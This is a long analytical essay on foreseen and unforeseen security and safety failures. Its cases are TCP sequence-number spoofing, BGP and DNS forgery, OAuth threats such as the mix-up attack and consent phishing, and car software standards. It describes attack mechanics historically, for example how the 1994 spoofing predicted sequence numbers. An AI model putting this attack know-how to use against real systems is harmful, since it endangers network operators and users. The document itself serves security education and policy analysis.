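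The sequence number was easy to guess on Berkeley systems, as Morris (1985) showed in *A Weakness in the 4.2BSD Unix TCP/IP Software*. The system kept one counter for all connections, adding 128 every second and 64 after each new connection. An attacker could open an ordinary connection, note the sequence number that came back, add 64 and use the result to forge a connection from a trusted machine. The trusted machine would normally cancel a connection it had not asked for, so Morris first flooded it with requests until it ignored further messages. The attacker could not see any output but could run commands on the target, which was enough to take it over.

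Berkeley's counter moved far more slowly than the TCP specification required. In 1989 Bellovin, in *Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite*, asked whether obeying the specification would have helped. It called for a clock that ticks every 4 microseconds. An attacker can probe the server, then send the forged request as soon as the reply arrives. The only unknown is the number of ticks in between, which depends on how long packets take to travel. If the attacker can predict that time to within 10 milliseconds, the number of candidates is

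10 ms ÷ 4 µs = 2,500

Bellovin estimated that an attacker making one try about every 5 seconds had a "reasonable likelihood" of success in 7,500 seconds and would almost certainly succeed within a day. If every try has an independent chance of 1 in 2,500, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − 1/2,500)ⁿ. That gives 45% for the 1,500 tries that fit into 7,500 seconds and 99.9% for the 17,280 that fit into a day, which is consistent with his estimates. A machine that followed the standard exactly was still open to attack. Bellovin preferred to fix this by encrypting the counter with a secret key, which would have taken a slow computer of the time a few thousandths of a second per connection.

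The warning was public, but few people acted on it. In November 1988 dmr (1988), a Bell Labs user, recommended Morris's paper to an online discussion group in a post titled *Morris Tech Report*. Two days later Gwyn (1988) replied under the same title that local experts thought the weakness had become harder to exploit. Bellovin later heard that analysts doing classified work had also studied such attacks and judged them infeasible.

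On 25 December 1994 someone used Morris's method against the computers of Tsutomu Shimomura, a researcher in San Diego. Bellovin attributes the attack to the hacker Kevin Mitnick. *Technical details of the attack described by Markoff in NYT* (Shimomura, 1995) contains the packet logs, which follow the method closely. The attacker sent 30 connection requests to keep a trusted server from replying, then opened 20 connections to the target to see how it numbered them. Each number was 128,000 higher than the one before. The last was 2,024,256,000, so the attacker predicted that the next would be 2,024,384,000 and acknowledged it without having seen it. The target accepted the connection. One command then set the target to trust every machine on the internet. The attacker sent the forged packets in less than 16 seconds.

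By June 1995 CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to computer attacks, had received reports of 170 address-forging attacks within a few weeks. Its *Heads-Up to Network Service Providers* (1995) described them as largely successful. At least 80 of the targets were name servers, routers and other machines that keep networks running.

Which of the five outcomes applies depends on whose foresight counts. The attack was not foreseen in the 1981 specification, but Morris and Bellovin did foresee it, and Bellovin had published a workable safeguard more than five years before it was used against Shimomura. For anyone who had read Bellovin's paper, the outcome was "foreseen but safeguard unused".

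### Twenty-seven years to a standard

Bellovin published a better repair in 1996. Simply choosing y at random would weaken the protection against delayed packets, so Bellovin (1996), in *Defending Against Sequence Number Attacks*, proposed

y = M + F(both addresses, both port numbers, secret)

M is the 4-microsecond clock. F is a cryptographic hash function that outsiders cannot compute without the secret. A port number identifies a program on a machine. Each pair of endpoints gets its own series of numbers, so an attacker can learn nothing about anyone else's series from their own connections. Within a series the numbers still rise with the clock, which preserves their original purpose.

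A vendor could adopt this without waiting for anyone else, because the machine at the other end works the same way however y is chosen. Still, adoption was patchy. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer body that writes internet standards, published the design only as information. Bellovin himself called it a palliative and considered cryptographic proof of identity the proper solution. According to Network World's *Old bugs don't die* (2001), vendors generally patched their systems after the 1994 attack but skipped the 1996 design because it seemed too hard.

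Many vendors added random steps to the old counter instead. In 2001 CERT/CC warned that this was not enough, because a sum of random steps is much more predictable than any single step. Suppose each step is equally likely to be anything from 0 to R. After 100 steps the total could be anywhere from 0 to 100R, but high and low steps mostly cancel. Its mean is 50R and its standard deviation is R√(100/12), or 2.9R, so 95% of the time it falls within 5.7R of the mean. The attacker has to search only about a ninth of the range, and that fraction shrinks with more steps.

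A cruder attack followed in 2004. An attacker who only wants to break a connection does not need the exact sequence number, because the receiver accepts a "reset" packet whose number falls anywhere in a window that was often 32,768 wide. About 131,000 packets (2³² ÷ 2¹⁵ = 2¹⁷) therefore cover every possibility. The most worrying targets were the long-lived connections over which routers exchange routes, although the US government expected routing to recover quickly once an attack stopped (alert *TA04 111A*).

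The 1996 design did not become a proposed standard until February 2012, in *Defending against Sequence Number Attacks* (Gont and Bellovin, 2012). Even then, TCP software only "should" use it, which in IETF language permits exceptions. In 2020 the security company Forescout examined 11 versions of TCP/IP software written for small devices such as medical equipment and industrial controllers. Its *Weak ISN Generation in Embedded TCP/IP Stacks* reported predictable sequence numbers in nine of them. Five used no random generator at all, and three of those five started from a constant and added constant steps, much as Berkeley Unix had. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, repeated the warning in *Multiple Embedded TCP/IP Stacks (Update B)* (2021). Forescout looked for weaknesses and did not count attacks, so its result is evidence that the safeguard was neglected but only weak evidence of harm.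 An attacker also gains much less from a correct guess when the connection is encrypted.

### Bellovin marks his own forecast

In 2004 Bellovin published *A Look Back at "Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite"*, which reprints his 1989 paper with commentary on how each part had aged. Few forecasts of technical failure have been reviewed in such detail.

| Warning or advice in 1989 | What Bellovin reported in 2004 | Verdict |
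| --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers will guess TCP sequence numbers | Little attention until Shimomura's case | Came true |
| False error messages can cut connections | Fairly common until the mid-1990s, then rarer as systems learned to treat most such messages as advisory | Came true, then largely prevented |
| False routes can divert traffic | For years the only attack in the paper not seen in use, until spammers adopted it | Came true late |
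| Forged DNS answers can misdirect users | Attackers did this and found other methods too | Came true, but understated |
| Email is open to forgery | True, but the paper predicted neither spam nor phishing | Partly right |
| "Redirect" messages can alter a machine's routes | Never a serious threat, since attackers had easier methods | Probably a false alarm |
| Hesiod, a system from MIT, shows how to secure DNS | It protects a reply in transit, but the server may hold false data | Wrong |
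| Cryptography can replace trust in addresses | Right in principle, but a scheme the paper recommended turned out to have a flaw | Too optimistic |

The attacks that used false error messages come closest to having been both foreseen and prevented. In October 1989, a few months after Bellovin's paper, the IETF published requirements for machines to treat most of these messages as advisory, and the attacks declined as systems complied.

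Although Bellovin was looking for misplaced trust, he missed a case that undercut his main argument, and someone pointed it out to him shortly after his paper appeared. He had criticised Berkeley's software for trusting addresses, but it actually looked up the name belonging to an address and trusted the name. Whoever controls a block of addresses also controls the names that such a lookup returns, so an attacker could claim the name of a trusted machine without having to guess anything.

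The 1989 paper's largest gap was deliberate. It excluded flaws in particular programs, because bugs come and go while a faulty protocol is very hard to change once millions of machines use it. By 2004, most break-ins came from buggy code or weak passwords, according to *TCP/IP Security Holes* (Bellovin, 2004). Nearly every hazard on Bellovin's 1989 list had materialised, but the list covered only a minority of incidents. On the two ratios used for the hospital lists, the paper would score very well for the share of listed hazards that materialised and below one half for the share of incidents foreseen.

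Bellovin gives no counts, so the second score rests on his judgement. He also warns against concluding that the protocols were sound. Attackers preferred bugs because they were easier to exploit, and if programmers had fixed them, more attackers would probably have turned to the protocols. Incident records show which weaknesses were easiest to attack, so a serious weakness can go unrecorded for years because an easier one exists.

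### False routes and forged names

Bellovin's interest in routing began with accidents. Someone at Bell Labs once plugged a new workstation into the wrong cable, and it gave itself the address of the machine that linked the local network to the others. He reasoned that anything that could happen by accident could also happen on purpose, so he used everyday faults to predict attacks.

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Each announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass the announcement on. The protocol used in the 1980s was fairly secure because the outlying networks all exchanged routing information with a single core. That layout could not cope with growth, and the protocol was replaced by the Border Gateway Protocol, which was more flexible but easier to attack. Checking a neighbour's identity does not solve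 the problem, as Bellovin had already noted in 1989, because the neighbour may be passing on false information from further away.

In April 1997 a small internet provider, known by its network number as AS 7007, began announcing that it had the best routes to most of the internet. Its staff switched off the faulty router, but the false routes had already spread, and the world's routing tables took more than four hours to settle.

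A narrower error in February 2008 took YouTube offline for about two hours. The Pakistani government had ordered providers to block the site, and Pakistan Telecom did so by announcing a false route that should have stayed inside the country. Pakistan Telecom's carrier passed the announcement on worldwide. YouTube was announcing a block of 1,024 addresses, and Pakistan Telecom announced 256 of them. Routers prefer the more specific route, so YouTube traffic from much of the world went to Pakistan.

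Signed route records, which the IETF standardised in 2012, address this kind of error. The holder of an address block signs a record stating which network may announce it and how finely that network may divide it. Other networks can then discard any announcement that contradicts the record. If YouTube had signed such a record and the carrier had checked it, the carrier would have dropped the 2008 announcement. The same check would have caught most of the 1997 routes, because AS 7007 presented itself as their origin.

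In May 2024, 35 years after Bellovin's paper, signed records covered more than half of IPv4 routes for the first time. A record only helps if other networks check it, which most of the largest carriers now do. It also verifies only the network at the end of a route, so an attacker can still claim to be a neighbour of the rightful holder and attract its traffic. The IETF standardised signatures for the whole path in 2017, but hardly any network uses them.

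Forged DNS answers have a similar history. A reply must repeat a 16-bit number from the question, so a blind forgery has one chance in 65,536. Bellovin pointed out in 1989 that some software always started these numbers at zero. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky showed that an attacker could trigger one question after another and keep guessing until a forgery succeeded. Vendors quickly randomised the port number as well, which raised the number of combinations to as many as 4 billion. The fuller remedy, DNSSEC, adds a signature to each record, so a false answer can be detected even after a server has accepted it. Its designers needed several attempts to get the details right, and operators did not sign the top level of the system until 2010. In the early 2020s fewer than 5% of .com names had signed records.

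Networks have been slow to adopt DNSSEC and signed routes partly because the first to sign or check gets little protection until others join in. This does not explain why vendors neglected sequence numbers, since a vendor could have protected its own customers immediately by fixing them.

### A compulsory section on security

By 1993 the instructions for writing internet specifications required every document to include a section on security. Many authors complied with a single sentence, "Security issues are not discussed in this memo." Guidelines the IETF adopted in 2003 ended that practice. Authors now have to state which attacks they considered, which they left out and why, and what risks remain for users.

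Bellovin, who was helping to run the IETF's security work at the time, thought designers had learned. SCTP, a transport protocol from 2000, required strong random numbers in the fields that correspond to TCP's sequence numbers. Reviewers caught a proposal that would have let network-management software read TCP sequence numbers. The IETF also stopped approving protocols whose only required login method was an unencrypted password. These examples are encouraging but anecdotal. Cryptography had become more practical and attacks more common over the same years, so designers might have improved without the rule.

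Disclosing weaknesses did less to change what people used. One old protocol lets a server query another machine to find out which of its users opened a connection, but whoever controls that machine can make it return any answer. The updated specification describes this weakness in its security section, but administrators kept using the protocol, mostly for logging. Bellovin set his own computer to answer every such query with a message calling the protocol completely pointless.

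The 2003 guidelines also have a limit similar to Bellovin's. Under them, authors should assume that an attacker controls the network but has not broken into the machines at either end. A specification can follow the guidelines and still offer no defence against the buggy code that Bellovin blamed for most break-ins.

### Was there a missed opportunity?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites this history as a warning for AI policy that early design choices are hard to undo. It was written by a group of researchers whom California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for advice after vetoing a bill on advanced AI models in September 2024. It argues that the internet's engineers built the first protocols for a small, trusted community, and that the weaknesses were locked in by the time the network became commercial. The report calls this a "missed opportunity to secure the internet".

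The report's main example is the worm released in November 1988 by Robert Tappan Morris, who had written the 1985 paper. It reached 5–10% of connected machines within a day. According to the report, which cites a 1976 article on computer crime and insecure operating systems, researchers had identified the underlying weaknesses "decades earlier".

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, replied to the March 2025 draft: "There was no such opportunity." It argued that in 1975 there were no personal computers and no Internet Protocol, and that nobody intended the research network to become a global public medium. Regulators, it said, would have guessed wrong about most of the later problems, and telephone companies and governments would have used the controls to protect their own interests. The group holds that people can anticipate problems three or four years ahead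 at most, so societies have to deal with them as they appear.

The worm is a poor example for the California group. It spread through flaws in the systems' software, as Spafford explained in an early analysis, and did not use the weakness that Morris had described in 1985, so Bellovin excluded it from his paper. "Decades earlier" would also mean the 1960s, before the internet existed, and the final report kept the phrase after the reply had pointed this out. The report's cost figures are also inconsistent. It puts the annual damage at "millions of dollars" and, in the next sentence, consumers' losses at 0.9–4.1% of GDP, which for the United States would be hundreds of billions.

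The sequence-number record is better evidence, and it also counts against the reply. Morris described the attack almost ten years before it was used against Shimomura, and Bellovin's warning about routing came more than four years early. But both men were studying protocols already in use, which is much easier than foreseeing how a new technology will change society. The California group's case therefore looks much stronger for the late 1980s than for 1975. By 1989 the defect had a published description and a practical repair, and a purchasing rule from the US government, which had paid for the protocols, might have got vendors to adopt it.

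Such a rule could not have secured routing at the time. Bellovin wrote in 1989 that route announcements were hard to sign because efficient public-key signatures did not yet exist.

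## Delegated online access: the 2013 threat list and its 2025 revision

OAuth 2.0 is a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account held elsewhere without sharing the password. For example, a photo-printing site can use it to fetch pictures from a customer's online storage. The IETF published OAuth 2.0 in October 2012, nine years after it began requiring authors to state which attacks they had considered. The OAuth working group went further than the rule required. In January 2013 it published a separate 71-page threat model, a statement of which attackers and attacks a design is meant to withstand.

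The standard has four parties:

- The resource owner is the user.
- The client is the program that wants access, such as the printing site.
- The authorization server asks the user for permission and issues tokens.
- The resource server holds the data and accepts the tokens.

One company, such as Google, often runs both servers and is then known as the provider. The most common procedure works like this:

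1. The client sends the user's browser to the authorization server, along with the client's identifier, a return address and the kinds of access it wants.
2. The user logs in there and approves the request.
3. The authorization server sends the browser to the return address with a short-lived code.
4. The client sends the code directly to the authorization server, usually with a secret of its own, and receives an access token.
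5. The client presents the access token to the resource server whenever it wants data.

An access token typically lasts minutes or hours. The client may also receive a refresh token, which lets it get new access tokens long after the user has left. Most access tokens work for anyone who holds them. Many websites also use OAuth to log people in, although its designers did not intend it for that.

### Fifty threats and what became of them

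*OAuth 2.0 Threat Model and Security Considerations* (RFC 6819; Lodderstedt, McGloin and Hunt, 2013) lists 50 threats and suggests countermeasures. It assumes an attacker with unlimited resources and full access to the network between the client and the servers. It does not estimate how likely each threat is, because that depends on how people use the protocol. Facebook had been using a draft of OAuth 2.0 since 2010, so the list was not purely a forecast.

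*Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (RFC 9700, by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues) revised the advice in January 2025. One reason it gives is that attackers were still exploiting known weaknesses, most of which the 2013 list had covered. OAuth had also been adopted by banks and health services, which needed stronger protection than its designers had planned for. The table compares the main threats.

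| Group | Threat | Advice in 2013 | Advice in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foreseen, safeguard kept | Attacker guesses a token | Use random values of at least 128 bits | No change |
| Foreseen, safeguard kept | Attacker reads tokens in transit | Encrypt the connections | No change |
| Foreseen, safeguard kept | Decoy page hides the real "Allow" button | Stop other sites embedding the permission page | Same, with a newer browser feature added |
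| Foreseen, safeguard replaced | Attacker inserts a stolen code into their own session | Check the return address again, or use another procedure | Tie each code to a one-time secret |
| Foreseen, safeguard replaced | Access token leaks from a web address | Keep lifetimes short | Stop putting access tokens in web addresses |
| Foreseen, safeguard replaced | Thief uses a stolen access token | Limit lifetime and powers, with a tie to the client as an option | Tie the token to a key that the client holds |
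| Absent in 2013 | Client confuses two providers (mix-up) | None | Have the provider identify itself in its reply |
| Absent in 2013 | Browser forwards the user's password to the client | None, and the standard allowed any type of redirect | Ban the type of redirect that causes it |
| Absent in 2013 | Client picks an identifier that matches a user's | None | Stop clients choosing such identifiers |

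A safeguard's survival in the 2025 revision shows that experts still trust it, which is weaker evidence that it works than a count of the attacks it stopped. The case for the safeguards is clearest for guessing attacks, which had defeated TCP, because an attacker trying a billion values a second would need about 5 × 10²¹ years on average to guess a particular 128-bit token.

The 2025 revision describes attacks under 17 headings. Eleven (65%) match threats on the 2013 list and five do not. The remaining one concerns servers behind a proxy that decrypts their traffic, a set-up the 2013 list told its operators to analyse for themselves. The 65% is close to the hospital results, but this is a coincidence, since it counts headings rather than incidents and the revision omits old threats for which it had no new advice.

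The 2013 list may also contain a false alarm. It warns that attackers could flood clients with made-up codes over unencrypted connections, causing each client to open an encrypted connection to the authorization server, which uses more computing resources. No well-known incident of this kind followed, and the revision does not discuss the attack.

Some of the 2013 advice later became a hazard. An attacker who obtains a victim's code can insert it into their own session with the real client, which then links the victim's data to the attacker's account. "OAuth 2.0 Threat Model and Security Considerations" (2013) suggested that clients could avoid this by using either of two other procedures. In the "implicit" procedure, the authorization server skips the code and puts the access token in the web address that returns the user to the client. In the "password" procedure, which the paper elsewhere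 warned against using except for migration from older systems, the user gives the client their password. The 2025 revision, "Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security", bans the password procedure and advises against the implicit one.

The case for the implicit procedure rested partly on how browsers behaved. The token sits after a # sign in the address, and browsers do not send that part to the website. But browsers now keep that part when a site redirects them. If the client's site has a page that forwards visitors to any address they request, an attacker can use that page to collect the token.

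The main 2013 defence against inserted codes was for the authorization server to check, in step 4, that the return address matched the one from step 1. Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues report that providers very often skipped this check, perhaps because the specification did not make its purpose clear. Its replacement, Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE), dates from 2015. The client generates a random secret for every request, sends a hash of it in step 1 and sends the secret itself in step 4. A code inserted into another session arrives with the wrong secret, so the server rejects it. PKCE also brought a new weakness, because some servers skipped its check if an attacker deleted the hash from the first message.

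### The mix-up attack

The mix-up attack can occur when a client uses several providers and one is dishonest or has been taken over by an attacker. Suppose a website accepts logins from an honest provider, H, and the attacker's provider, A, and uses the same return address for both.

1. The user chooses A, and the client makes a note of this and sends the browser there.
2. A immediately redirects the browser to H, replacing the client's identifier at A with its identifier at H, which is public.
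3. The user logs in at H and approves the request.
4. H sends the browser back to the client with a code.
5. The client still believes that it is dealing with A, so it sends H's code to A.

If the client has no secret registered with H, the attacker can exchange the code for an access token and read the user's data. Otherwise, the attacker can start a new login at the client and insert the code to get in as the user.

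An alert user might notice in step 3 that they had landed at the wrong provider. In a second version of the attack, the user chooses H, and an attacker on the same Wi-Fi network changes the choice to A in the browser's first request, which is unencrypted. The user then sees only the provider they expected.

Fett, Küsters and Schmitz discovered the attack while trying to prove that OAuth was secure (*A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0*, 2016). They built a mathematical model of the web, including browser windows, cookies, scripts and redirects, whereas most earlier researchers had looked for mistakes in particular products. Their model let the attacker run clients and providers. They then defined three properties that OAuth should have: an attacker should not be able to reach a user's data, log in as the user, or make the user's session run on the attacker's account.

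The attempted proof exposed four attacks, including the mix-up and the forwarded password in the table. The researchers had modeled everyone as following the 2013 advice, so these attacks could affect even developers who did. They confirmed the mix-up on two real software packages and reported it to the working group. After adding fixes to the model, they proved all three properties.

In 2013 Lodderstedt, McGloin and Hunt assumed that a client would know the authorization server's address in advance or get it from a resource server it already knew. An impostor would then have to fake that address, and the certificate check would expose the fake. The mix-up attack broke this assumption. The attacker doesn't need to fake an address because its server has its own, with a valid certificate, and the client connects to it on purpose.

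The 2013 threat list excluded clients that find their providers while running, such as a mail program that can connect to any company's server. This failure was therefore out of scope for those clients, but the list did not foresee it for ordinary websites with a fixed set of login buttons. Clients that find their providers while running have since become common, and protocols for AI agents also rely on them.

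A simple fix is for H to include its name in the reply and for the client to stop if that name differs from the one it noted in step 1. The working group drafted this fix in 2016, but the IETF did not publish it as a standard until 2022. There is little evidence of harm, although the 2025 revision reports that a related attack has been observed in practice. Researchers have continued to find new attacks, and *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2025) began extending the revision less than a year after it appeared.

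### The Google Docs scam

On 3 May 2017 many Gmail users received an email, often from someone they knew, offering to share a document. *OAUTH phishing against Google Docs* (Zdrnja, 2017) reported that day that the link led to Google's real authorization server. The page asked for access to the user's email and contacts on behalf of an app called "Google Docs", which was unconnected to Google. Trend Micro's *Attack Uses Fake Google Docs Application to Access Gmail Accounts* explains that the app, which never asked for a password, then sent the same message to everyone in the victim's contact list. Google said that it stopped the scam within about an hour and that fewer than 0.1% of Gmail users were affected, which could mean up to a million people.

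A developer named André DeMarre had described this trick more than five years earlier, in an October 2011 thread on the working group's mailing list called *Phishing with Client Application Name Spoofing*. He imagined someone registering an app under the name "Google, Inc." with another company's service. Users would see that they were on the service's real site and trust the name it displayed. He added that the app could post links from its victims' accounts, "becoming a sort of worm". He thought checking every developer's identity would be very expensive, as it was for certificate authorities. He suggested instead that the page display "An application calling itself Google, Inc." and the app's web address.

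The working group liked the idea. McGloin, one of the threat model's three authors, agreed that it needed a section, and in January 2012 DeMarre offered to write the text in "one or two days" but never did. A week after the scam, he apologised and asked whether the planned revision should cover the threat. Lodderstedt promised to add it, but none of the 17 headings in the 2025 revision covers it.

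DeMarre's was not the only warning. Proofpoint, a security company, also lists a 2014 blog post that criticised how Google's permission page communicated risk.

The published threat model covered dishonest clients in general, but it relied mainly on the user to compare the app's name with the program they thought they were using. That check is useless when the attacker has chosen the name. The threat model acknowledged that malicious software could trick people into approving almost anything, and it offered no solution "because none is known".

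However, the 2013 threat list also advised providers to show users only the details they could verify and to point out any they couldn't. Google's page showed the false name without a warning. Tom's Hardware noted that clicking on the name exposed the deception, but few users would think to do so. Checking the name was therefore "foreseen but safeguard inadequate", and the advice about unverified details was "foreseen but safeguard unused". Google began warning users about unverified apps that July.

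The method still works elsewhere. *Clicking 'Allow' on a Google and Microsoft permission screens could give hackers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in September that the FBI had warned of similar scams. Formal analysis would not have prevented them, because the protocol works as designed when a user approves a dishonest app.

### Stolen tokens

An attacker can avoid the permission page by stealing tokens that users have already approved. On 12 June 2026 Klue, a Canadian market-intelligence company, discovered an intruder in the systems that connected it to its customers' accounts. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports that the intruder reached customers' data in Salesforce, where companies keep their sales records, and in similar services. At least five of the affected customers were cybersecurity firms, according to *Klue Breach Enables Hackers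 to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026).

The breach was part of a wider campaign by a criminal group called ShinyHunters. SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) puts the number of victims at up to 700 in a year. The group first persuaded Salesforce users to approve a malicious app, and later stole tokens from suppliers such as Klue. One break-in at a supplier could give the group access to hundreds of customers' accounts.

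The 2013 list includes a threat almost identical to this theft, in which someone who breaks into a web application could obtain every refresh token stored there. But its countermeasures were ordinary server security and stronger proof of the client's identity, and an intruder deep inside the client's systems may be able to get past both. The case therefore fits the category "foreseen but safeguard inadequate". The 2025 advice to tie tokens to a key helps only if the thief cannot also take or use the key, and for access tokens it is a "should" rather than a requirement.

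On 15 September 2026, the US government's standards institute, NIST, published final guidelines on protecting tokens, intended to help organisations avoid exposing them to attackers (NIST, 2026). An executive order had called for guidance on how cloud providers manage tokens and cryptographic keys (Wiley Connect, *Updates to NIST Cybersecurity Guidance Show Continued Focus on Cloud Services*). The draft, Galluzzo and Regenscheid's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (2025), was for federal agencies and cloud providers. According to Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud, federal systems*, it warned of weaknesses in how they protect, check and revoke tokens.

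Intruders had already forged tokens in 2023, using a stolen Microsoft signing key, and read US officials' email. NIST was therefore responding to known attacks. The Klue theft took place between its draft and final versions.

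## Car software: failures that fell outside the scope

By the early 1990s, software controlled the engine and the anti-lock brakes in many ordinary cars, so a programming mistake could kill someone, but there were few accidents on record to learn from. In 1994 the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA), a group of companies in the British car industry, published general guidelines that recommended using only the safer parts of a programming language. MISRA C followed in 1998 and applied this advice to C, a language that gives programmers close control of the hardware but does little to catch their mistakes.

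Other industries adopted the MISRA C rules too, and their experience prompted a major revision in 2004, according to *A Rationale-Based Classification* (2021). The first edition had 127 rules. Perforce's *MISRA C:2023 Rule Enforcement* lists 221 in the 2023 edition.

One MISRA C rule prohibits storing a value inside the condition of an if statement. In C, a single equals sign stores a value and a double one compares two values. A programmer who mistakenly types "if (speed = 0)" instead of "if (speed == 0)" sets the speed to zero instead of checking it, and the program may still run.

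Another rule advises against turning a plain number into a pointer, which is a variable that holds a memory address. If the number is wrong, the program may overwrite unrelated data, and the failure may appear far from its cause. But car software sometimes needs this conversion to control hardware by writing to fixed addresses, so MISRA C allows documented exceptions. *The MISRA C Coding Standard and its Role* (2018) explains that programmers must show that the exception is necessary and safe, in a way a colleague can check quickly.

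### Do broken rules point to faulty code?

Boogerd and Moonen (2008), in *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards*, tested the rules on software from the Dutch chip company NXP. It ran a small plug-in device that let phones receive television. NXP's programmers had not followed MISRA C on this project, so the code contained thousands of violations. The test had four steps:

1. Run an automatic checker on 214 successive versions of the code and record every line that broke a rule.
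2. Use the project's records to find the lines that programmers had changed to fix a reported fault.
3. Work out, for each rule, what share of the offending lines programmers later changed in a fix.
4. Compare that share with the 17% expected from picking lines at random.

The code broke 72 of the 141 rules in the 2004 edition. Violations of nine of those 72 rules identified faulty lines significantly better than chance, and violations of 29 never identified one. Taken together, the violations were worse than random selection at identifying faulty lines.

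At most five of the nine rules pass a correct significance test. The other four had only two violations each, one of which fell on a faulty line. Two lines picked at random would include at least one faulty line with probability 1 − 0.83² = 31%, so this result is no evidence that a rule works. The four rules looked significant because the test used the probability of more than one hit, 0.17² = 3%, instead of at least one.

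In *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults*, Boogerd and Moonen (2009) repeated the work on about 40 releases of a component for NXP's televisions. This time the code broke 88 rules, and violations of 10 of them predicted faults better than chance. Boogerd and Moonen write that only one rule did well in both projects, though their tables show two. One requires programmers to declare a function's inputs before calling it, and the other discourages them from changing a counter inside a longer expression.

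Neither of the sample rules above did well in both projects. The phone software stored a value inside a condition 121 times, and programmers changed only about 1% of those lines in a fix. The rule about numbers and pointers did worse than chance in the phone software, at 5%, but was among the ten successful rules in the television component.

Boogerd and Moonen warn that enforcing every rule could make software less reliable, because any edit can introduce a new fault. An older study put that risk at 15% for fault corrections. At that rate, if 5% of violations mark a real fault, correcting 100 violations would remove about five faults and add 15. This argument applies to cleaning up existing code, since programmers who follow the rules from the start make no extra edits. The rules may also prevent mistakes, which then never appear in the records. *The MISRA C Coding Standard and its Role*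 likewise describes the aim as preventing errors rather than finding bugs.

The same researchers extended the method to three industrial projects in *Using Software History to Guide Deployment of Coding Standards* (2009). No independent team appears to have repeated the test, and none of the software in the first two studies came from a car. The results are still a reason to doubt that anyone can learn much about safety by counting violations.

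### How ISO 26262 rates a danger

MISRA C concerns how programmers write code. ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization published in November 2011, starts from the harm a fault could do. It is the car industry's main standard for functional safety, meaning protection against harm from malfunctioning electronics or software. Engineers imagine a malfunction in a particular driving situation and rate it on three scales:

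- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries.
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often a car is in that situation. E4 means more than about 10% of driving time.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and describes how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. C3 means that fewer than 90% of them could.

A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D. Adding the ratings gives the same result, where a total of 7 means A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. A hazard with a lower total, or a zero on any scale, needs only ordinary quality management.

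If the throttle opened fully by itself in city traffic, the result could be fatal (S3). Cars spend much of their time in traffic (E4), and many drivers would fail to stop in time (C3). These ratings add up to 10 (3 + 4 + 3), which gives ASIL D. If engineers believed that 95% of drivers could brake safely to a stop, the controllability rating would fall to C2 and the level to ASIL C. ASIL D requires the strictest development methods and has a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours of operation.

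The rating leaves out how likely the malfunction is, so engineers don't have to make the kind of guess that hospital teams made badly. They still have to think of the malfunction before they can rate it.

The standard applies only when a system departs from what its designers intended. It therefore leaves out two problems that both mattered within seven years: an attacker who sends valid commands to a working system, and a system that does what its designers specified but misjudges the road.

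### Toyota, Jeep and Uber

Toyota's case predates the standard, but it shows how much can depend on where the standard's scope ends. In 2009 and 2010 the company recalled millions of cars after reports of sudden acceleration. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked NASA to look for an electronic cause. NASA reported in February 2011 that it had found no electronic fault that explained the reports, but added that this did not prove there was none. The transport secretary, Ray LaHood, left out that caveat and announced that there was no electronic cause. NHTSA blamed sticking accelerators and floor mats that trapped the pedal, and suspected that many drivers had pressed the wrong pedal.

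In October 2013, an Oklahoma jury heard different evidence in a case about a 2007 crash of a 2005 Camry, which injured the driver, Jean Bookout, and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, a software expert for the plaintiffs, testified that a single corrupted bit in memory could stop the task that controlled the throttle and leave the throttle open, and that the backup checks would not reliably catch this. NASA had understood that the main memory corrected such errors automatically, but Barr found that it didn't in this model. The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million. Toyota settled before the jury could set punitive damages.

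The two findings conflict less than they appeared to in the headlines. NASA found no proof that electronics had caused the reported events, while Barr showed how they could have. A corrupted bit disappears when the driver switches off the car, so nobody could show that this corruption had occurred in Bookout's car. Barr also counted more than 80,000 violations of MISRA C, but the NXP results suggest that a violation count alone is weak evidence of faults.

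ISO 26262 would not have covered the accidents if floor mats and sticking pedals caused them, because those are mechanical problems. If Barr was right that software was at fault, the failure was exactly the kind the standard is meant to prevent, through measures such as protecting memory and monitoring critical tasks. The Camry was designed years before the standard appeared, so the case does not show whether those measures would have worked.

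The Jeep case falls more clearly outside the scope. In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network while a journalist drove it on a motorway. They entered through the entertainment system, replaced the software on a chip connected to the car's internal network and sent commands from there. They cut the drive to the wheels, and in a car park they disabled the brakes. Like the early internet protocols, the internal network had no way to verify who had sent a message. Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

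This was a demonstration, and no comparable criminal attack on a moving car has come to light. University researchers had published similar attacks in 2010 and 2011, before ISO 26262 came out, so the failure belongs under "left out of scope". ISO/SAE 21434, published in August 2021, covers such attacks. It requires engineers to work out how an attacker could reach each part of the car, how feasible that would be and how much harm it could do. A 2020 UN regulation also made security management a condition for approving new models in the countries that apply it, including EU members.

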